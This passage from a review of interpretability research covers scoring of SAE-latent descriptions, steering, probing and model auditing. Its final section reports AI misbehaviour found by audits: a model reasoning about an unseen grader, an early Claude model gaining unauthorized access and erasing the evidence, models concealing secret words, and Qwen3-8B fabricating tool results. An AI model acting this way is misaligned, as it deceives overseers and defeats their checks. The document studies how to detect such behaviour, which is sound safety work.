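| Explainer model | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

The variation in the first row is the most troubling, because drawing a new sample from the same collection doesn't change the latent. Some of the variation in the second row could be genuine, since a latent for programming terms should score badly on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text. Fuzzing scores changed even after a rewording that kept the meaning.

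Averages over many latents hide most of this variation. Across four text collections, the average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but most of the ten best latents in one draw were not among the ten best in the next. The averages are also a weak basis for comparing SAE designs, because the differences between designs were small and the design that scored higher changed from one test to another. The study used only one judge model and a few SAEs, so the exact proportions may not hold for other judges or SAEs. Its advice to repeat the draw and to report the text collection, the sampling method and the explainer takes little effort to follow.

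Papers still often report such scores as their main results. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average of 0.866 for 100 neurons as evidence that its architecture makes neurons more interpretable. GPT-4o-mini classified 20 passages per neuron. The 2,000 judgements give a fairly precise average for this one set-up, but 20 are too few to score a particular neuron precisely. If the judge gets 17 of 20 right, its long-run accuracy on that neuron could easily be anywhere from 64% to 95%. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept in each, which is useful support.

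### Several descriptions, and descriptions of effects

A single phrase can't describe a neuron that responds to unrelated things. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sort them into five groups by meaning, and have a model describe each group. PRISM uses only the texts, whereas Goodfire's method sorts a neuron's firings by the circuits involved.

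To score a description, they have a model write ten texts that fit it and compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts:

AUROC = pairs in which the fitting text has the higher activation / all pairs

If a unit's activations are 5 and 1 on two texts that fit its description and 0, 2 and 3 on three random texts, the fitting text has the higher activation in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67, compared with 0.5 for chance.

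| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of the five | One description from an earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the first column, but the best of five descriptions will usually beat a single description even if the method is no better. A fairer comparison would be with the best of five descriptions from the earlier method. The GPT-2 XL result is still encouraging, because the five descriptions were on average as accurate as the single one and presumably cover more of what the neuron does. For the SAE latents, the average description was worse than chance. These latents had the most similar descriptions of all the units tested, so dividing their texts into five groups may have produced distinctions that don't affect the latent's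 activation.

Other units are easier to describe from their effects than from their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It is active wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those places have no simple property in common, so its description scored only 0.6 on detection. An explainer can describe the latent much more easily if it sees what the model writes when the latent is turned up. The neuron that adds "John" to the output, whether the topic is the Gospels or password cracking, is similar.

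Descriptions of a unit's effect on the model's output should be tested on how well they predict that effect. Kopf and colleagues included descriptions by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which also draw on a unit's influence on the output, and these had AUROC scores between 0.55 and 0.58. But AUROC here measures how well a description matches the texts that activate a unit, so correctly predicting what the unit makes the model write does not raise the score. It would be clearer to store two phrases for each unit, one for when it is active and one for its effect on the output, and to score them separately.

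### A restricted language

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes up the suggestion of a more formal notation. Its language extends regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text, with patterns based on meaning. The researchers developed it by looking through thousands of latents and adding a component whenever they repeatedly saw something the language couldn't express.

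| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "hour" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "wait", "waited", "waiting" |
| Field | Words and phrases on a topic | For drinks: "coffee", "red wine" |
| Context | A pattern, but only in a certain kind of text | "waited" in restaurant reviews |

A description can also put components in sequence, list them as alternatives or make one optional. Instead of "mentions waiting", the explainer must now specify either the lexeme "wait", which excludes "it took forever", or the field "waiting", which includes it.

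GPT-4o-mini wrote and judged descriptions of latents from GPT-2 and Gemma 2, both in this restricted language and in ordinary English. The restricted descriptions were about as accurate as the English ones. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two methods that use English. When given different samples of the texts that activate a latent, GPT-4o-mini wrote the identical description 33.6% of the time in the restricted language, compared with 0% and 12.2% with the English methods. Identical descriptions make it easier to notice that two latents do the same thing.

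Boggust and colleagues then ran a study with 24 AI experts from their own institution and 12 latents from GPT-2. Each participant read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the latent and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was

score = highest activation on the three phrases − activation on the near miss

The score is 7 when the activations are 9, 4 and 0 on the phrases and 2 on the near miss. Participants did at least as well with the restricted language as with English on 9 of the 12 latents. One latent was active on times of day followed by "p.m." Everyone given the restricted description included "p.m.", but one participant given the English description wrote about the evening without it.

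English descriptions sometimes worked better than restricted ones. For example, a latent for days of the week was most active when the day appeared in a full sentence. The restricted description led many participants to write just "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly, while the English description mentioned "specific events" and prompted longer phrases.

The study is a good model for testing descriptions, because near misses show whether a person knows where the feature stops applying. It is weaker evidence for the formal language itself, because the English descriptions came from the method whose descriptions had a median length of 139 characters, and participants may have benefited from shorter descriptions rather than from formal ones. The study also used only latents for which both descriptions were accurate, which excludes the difficult cases.

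The notation doesn't remove vagueness either, because it fixes how the parts of a description combine, but the meaning of each field still depends on ordinary words. A latent active on names such as Taylor Swift was described with the field "musician", but "guitarist" fits it too. A field called "bad service" would still leave it unclear whether late deliveries or self-service cafeterias count.

### People and model judges

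People can test descriptions the same way a judge model does. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a model that retrieves medical texts, five medical experts read descriptions of latents and rated from 1 to 4 whether each latent would be active on a given passage. Their average ratings correlated with the latents' actual behaviour at 0.81. Taken together, the experts were right on 27 of 30 passages. On the other three, they expected the latent to be inactive but it was active, so the descriptions were, if anything, slightly too narrow.

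The researchers drew these 30 latents from the 60 with the highest automated scores. The result shows that descriptions a model judge rates highly can also be useful to specialists. It can't show whether people and the judge would disagree about the other descriptions, such as by the judge giving low scores to ones a doctor would have found clear.

People need a well-designed test to judge descriptions, just as models do. Feldhus and Kopf report that human evaluations most commonly show people a unit's strongest examples and ask whether the description fits. A person who sees only those examples can miss the same things as the explainer. Most people shown ten passages containing "2000" would accept "years" as the description. Asking them to predict activations on new passages, or to write near misses, gives them a chance to catch such mistakes.

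In the PRISM study, people also checked how varied a unit's descriptions are. Seven people labelled the groups of passages for eight units and rated how well the labels belonged together. Their ratings mostly agreed with the automated ones. For one mixed neuron in GPT-2 XL, a person's rating was 0.40 and the automated score was 0.38. Eight units are too few to estimate how often human and automated ratings would disagree.

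The semantic regex study suggests how a description can mislead a reader and still score well. One latent was active on forms of "expected to". Its English description was accurate but added that the phrase often indicates anticipation about future events. A participant took this as a requirement and offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a sentence that would narrowly fail to activate the latent, but the latent was strongly active on it. A detection test made of ordinary passages would rarely include such a sentence, so the extra detail would barely lower the description's score.

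A judge model may also give a description a low score because it is unfamiliar with the notation. Boggust and colleagues found that judge models sometimes misread the restricted language, while participants mostly understood it after a short introduction and one example. They leave open whether model judges capture what people need from a description. A direct comparison would take latents from the whole range of automated scores, give people and the judge the same passages, including near misses, and measure their agreement with kappa, as for two annotators.

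## Whether explanations help people predict, steer or audit a model

An accurate description of a latent may still be useless. Suppose a restaurant owner learns that a latent for slow service was active on a three-star review. The owner wants to predict whether the model will also take a star off a review that calls the wait "leisurely". If the features are well chosen, someone who has the explanation should predict this better than someone who has only read the review.

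If the explanation doesn't help, the rating may depend on a different feature from the one the researcher chose. The researcher may also have chosen the right feature but represented it with a direction that misses polite complaints. Or the direction may be fine but its description misleading. Any of these faults could produce a poor score, so researchers need a further test to tell them apart.

### People guessing the next word

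Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Many methods explain this by highlighting "from", which accounts for the "-ing" but not for why the model preferred "barking" to "crying". Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore compared two candidate words. One of their methods erases each input word in turn:

importance = (fall in the score of "barking") − (fall in the score of "crying")

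If erasing "dog" lowers the first score by 3 and the second by 0.5, its importance is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If erasing "from" lowers both scores by 4, its importance is 0.

Ten graduate students in machine learning read sentences with two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. They gave 4,000 answers, about 800 for each kind of explanation. GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word in half the sentences, so a student who always picked the right word would match its choice only half the time. The gradient methods in the table estimate importance from slopes.

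| Explanation | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient, ordinary | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Every kind of explanation raised accuracy, but by four points at most. The contrastive versions led to about a dozen more correct answers in 800 than the ordinary ones, a difference Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant after allowing for differences between participants and word pairs. With erasure, the contrastive version raised the share of explanations rated useful by 18 points but accuracy by only 1.5. Asking people whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor way to measure how much it did. Their ratings were still somewhat related to accuracy, since they guessed correctly 70.5% of the time when they found a contrastive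 erasure explanation useful and 53.7% when they didn't.

Accuracy stayed close to 50%, with or without an explanation, on sentences where GPT-2 was wrong, the cases where a prediction would be most valuable.

The features here are the words of the sentence, so nobody could misunderstand their descriptions. Erasure also measures each word's effect directly, so errors in locating the features are unlikely to explain the small gain. The problem is probably the features themselves, since a list of influential words doesn't show how the words combine. Researchers could test this by giving participants larger units, such as "the subject is an animal", and seeing whether accuracy rises.

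In more recent studies, people had to predict when a latent would be active rather than what the model would write. The participants were 24 AI experts who tested semantic regexes in 2025 and five medical experts who rated latents in 2026.

### AI agents predicting the effect of an edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used AI agents as the predictors, which let them test explanations on thousands of ordinary conversations. An investigator model looks for surprising behaviour, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was given a function called randomNum(max, min) and, in 26 of 30 responses, misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

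The researchers turned each of these experiments into a claim that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the rest. A predictor agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims for this predictor and two other models.

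| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder (NLA) | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE latents | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two of them clearly worsened Gemini's performance. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. Using another model to tune the prompts and settings overnight did not improve the results.

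The agents used what they read. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards predicting that the edit wouldn't matter. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

One example shows how an explanation can make a reader more confident and less accurate. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default value for an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent concluded that the name came from Gemma's own knowledge and that changing the default would make no difference. Changing it eliminated the behaviour. Without the NLA, the agent had noticed where the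 name came from and leaned towards the right answer. The descriptions suggested a plausible reason, and nothing in them showed that a better one was missing.

Karvonen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models to explain their own behaviour in prose. The explanations helped weak models predict that behaviour, but misled strong ones with specific, confident predictions that were often wrong. A strong predictor presumably loses more accuracy by trusting a bad explanation. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

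### Why the activation tools didn't help

The tools found the right features. Their outputs almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but left out the connection between them. The NLA's descriptions stated that what the edit changed had caused the behaviour for only three of 479 claims about edits that did matter. Weaker hints of a causal link were common, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by just 0.001.

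The result is therefore evidence mainly against the descriptions, or against reading activations at all to answer causal questions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest the second possibility, that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done under another prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also consider a third, that activations contain this information but current tools don't extract it.

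Researchers could help decide between these possibilities by training a probe on activations to predict directly whether each edit matters. If the probe did better than a predictor given only the transcript, the activations would contain useful information that the tools miss.

Another of their experiments gives some indirect evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen. Llama predicted the effects just as well, and the result was the same when the models swapped roles. If a model's activations contained much extra information about its own counterfactual behaviour, the model with access to them might have had an advantage. But another team did find such an advantage with the same two models on a narrower task, so the question is still open.

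The test excluded interventions because changing Gemma's activations would come close to running the experiment that the agent had to predict. The rule is reasonable, but it excludes the methods best suited to finding causes. A fairer test of those methods would let the agent intervene on one conversation and then predict the effect of editing another.

### Detecting and steering a named concept

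Steering means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests both steering and detection. It uses 500 concepts, taken from published descriptions of SAE latents, for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote examples for each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The test texts included near misses that used a related word in another sense.

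For steering, a judge model rated concept, instruction and fluency from 0 to 2, as in the tests of coined words, and the total is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores 0.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
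|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between mean activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

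The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries. Choosing latents with labelled examples instead of by their descriptions raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the descriptions account for much of the poor detection score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the descriptions tend to concern individual words and miss more abstract concepts. But simple word counts did almost as well as the latents chosen with labelled examples, which suggests that many of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone.

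Better detection didn't lead to better steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. A direction that separates two kinds of text may not be one the model uses to generate text, as the failed searches for a carry in addition problems also suggest. The table's steering results therefore can't show whether the dictionaries lack suitable latents or Wu and colleagues selected the wrong ones.

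In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took posts from Stack Exchange forums, where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active in posts with a particular tag. After discarding rare tags and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as Wu and colleagues' LoRA baseline, though still less well than prompting. Randomly sampled latents with their published descriptions did about as badly as before.

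The dictionaries contain some latents that steer well, but they may not contain one for every concept a person might request. Jørgensen and Hansen could drop tags that had no good match, while AxBench fixes its concepts in advance. The tags were also simpler than many of AxBench's concepts, and prompting also worked better on the tags than on those concepts.

The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their old descriptions, so better descriptions account for only part of the improvement. To separate the effects of selection and description properly, researchers could give both selection methods the same list of concepts, then report how many concepts have no suitable latent and the average score for the rest.

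### Probes built from latents

Labelled examples make a known concept easier to detect, and they were available in all of these comparisons. SAE latents might still be useful when labels are few or unreliable. If a single latent represents "slow service", a probe that uses a few latents should need fewer examples to find it, and be less likely to learn an accidental pattern, than a probe that uses the thousands of numbers in an activation.

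In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improve probes, using 113 datasets with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They trained each SAE probe on up to 128 latents, choosing those whose average values differed most between the two classes. Picking the best of many SAE probes by their test results would favour SAEs, so the team asked whether a researcher who chooses a method using separate validation data would do better with SAE probes among the options.

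With plenty of data, such a researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and get slightly worse results on average than without that option. The team then reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and randomly mislabelled up to half the examples. SAE probes didn't help on average in any of these conditions. They also generalised less well than ordinary probes when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as when they were in another language.

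One SAE probe meant to detect the phrase "living room" included a latent for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the probe on texts unlike its training data, so the problem here was the selection of latents rather than the dictionary.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that SAE probes also did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests that used unfamiliar tricks to get past a model's safety training. They offered two explanations. The model may have no single concept of "harmful intent", and the linear probe could be combining many other concepts. Or the model may have such a concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. A probe trained only on requests about weapons could help distinguish these explanations, since it should also detect requests about fraud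 if the model uses one concept for both.

Marks, whose team developed SHIFT, objects that these experiments don't test SAEs very directly. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not improve a probe, because a classifier based on a few sensible concepts won't necessarily generalise better than one that uses everything. Smith's team replies that SAEs should help with tasks people care about if they are to justify the effort spent on them, and that the size of the gap suggests the SAEs missed the right concepts.

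Artificial data could distinguish between these explanations, because the researcher can give a probe the true features. If that probe still didn't beat an ordinary one, a better SAE wouldn't help. Some evidence suggests that SAEs are part of the problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features in artificial data, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

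### What these comparisons say about discovery

Supervised methods usually outperform SAEs in AxBench and the probing experiments. This is unsurprising, because they can fit a direction to the labels, while an SAE has to divide its latents among everything in its training text. A restaurant owner who already has 100 reviews labeled for slow service therefore has good reason to train a supervised method on them.

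These results don't rule out the argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are useful for discovery, but SAEs should be compared with simple methods there too. Smith and colleagues' one positive finding was that latents helped them quickly find accidental patterns in their dataset, and they think they could probably have found these without an SAE, given more time. Marks also reports that deleting gendered words from the biographies does well on the task he used for SHIFT. He concludes that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still sees value in a method that can remove a known unwanted signal without labels for it.

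Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which NLAs had revealed the cause of a puzzling behaviour, including Claude's Russian answers to English prompts. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for hypotheses. For every behaviour and model, the correct cause was among the first three hypotheses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian answers, Claude Opus 4.1 gave faulty training data as its first hypothesis in nine of ten attempts.

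This weakens the claim that the NLA was needed to think of these causes, but less than it seems to, because the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers and may have emphasised the right details. Three guesses also still need checking, and the NLA's descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look at the training data first.

A convincing test of discovery would use problems whose causes only the organisers know. One team would get the latents or NLA descriptions, and another would get the same texts, the same amount of time and a language model to suggest ideas. If both teams found the causes equally often, the features might be real and well described without being much use for discovery.

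### How reliable steering is

To steer with a latent, researchers usually fix its value at some number α and leave the rest of the activation alone:

x′ = x + (α − f)d

Here f is the latent's ordinary value and d is its direction. If x = (3, 4), f = 2 and d = (0.6, 0.8), setting α to 12 gives (9, 12), which is three times as long as x. A large change like this may take the model well outside its normal range. In AxBench, stronger steering always made responses follow the instruction less well.

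In one example published by Anthropic, researchers set a latent for transit infrastructure in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its maximum value, and the model's advice for getting to a nearby shop changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce results like this with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They succeeded in basic cases, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the steering and the context. They also had trouble telling apart latents for similar themes. Because they used a different model and different SAEs, their results don't show how well the original latents work in Claude.

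When steering results are sensitive to strength and layer, the intervention method is the first thing to doubt. A latent may represent a concept well and still need a different steering strength (α) from its neighbour. AxBench allows for this by choosing the strength on five instructions and testing it on five others. If steering still fails on new prompts after this tuning, the problem is more likely to be the latent or its description.

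One paper's title describes a latent for coffee that is active on coffins. A researcher could test a latent like this on "espresso" and "coffer". If it is active on "coffer" but not on "espresso", it probably responds to the spelling, and "words beginning with coff" would be a better description. If it is active on all of these words, it may mix two features, which would be a problem with the dictionary. The researcher could then turn the latent up while the model writes and check whether the output has more mentions of coffee, more mentions of coffins or more words with that spelling.

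### Auditing models that hide something

The tools that gave no benefit in the test by Karvonen and colleagues had done well in auditing games. The NLA succeeded with the altered Claude Haiku 3.5, and activation oracles have recovered secret words from models trained to conceal them. A good strategy with the oracle is to read the activation at the start of the model's turn and look for concepts that don't appear in the conversation.

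That strategy works because training a model to keep one secret leaves something unusual in its activations. When Gemma misread the randomNum function, there was nothing unusual to find, since the cause was two parameter names visible among hundreds of other words. Success in the games therefore shows that the tools can reveal a hidden concept, but not that an auditor can use them to identify which visible feature caused a behaviour.

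According to Bazzani and Mossing, researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. In another audit, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access and then removed the evidence. The NLA described this as an attempt to avoid detection. An auditor could see from the transcript that the evidence was gone, but had no independent record of the motive to check the description against.

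Bazzani and Mossing tested for a simpler kind of concealment. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where the model invented a result without admitting it. They checked whether the NLA's descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, this check gave a false alarm about 1% of the time. The detection rate varied too much between training runs to be used for comparing NLA designs.

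A missed fabrication in this test could mean that Qwen doesn't represent the result as invented, or that it does and the NLA omits this from its explanation. A probe trained on honest and invented results could help distinguish the two, provided it also works on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. The auditor should also get the full transcript, including the failed tool call, because a careful reader might catch the invention without looking inside the model.
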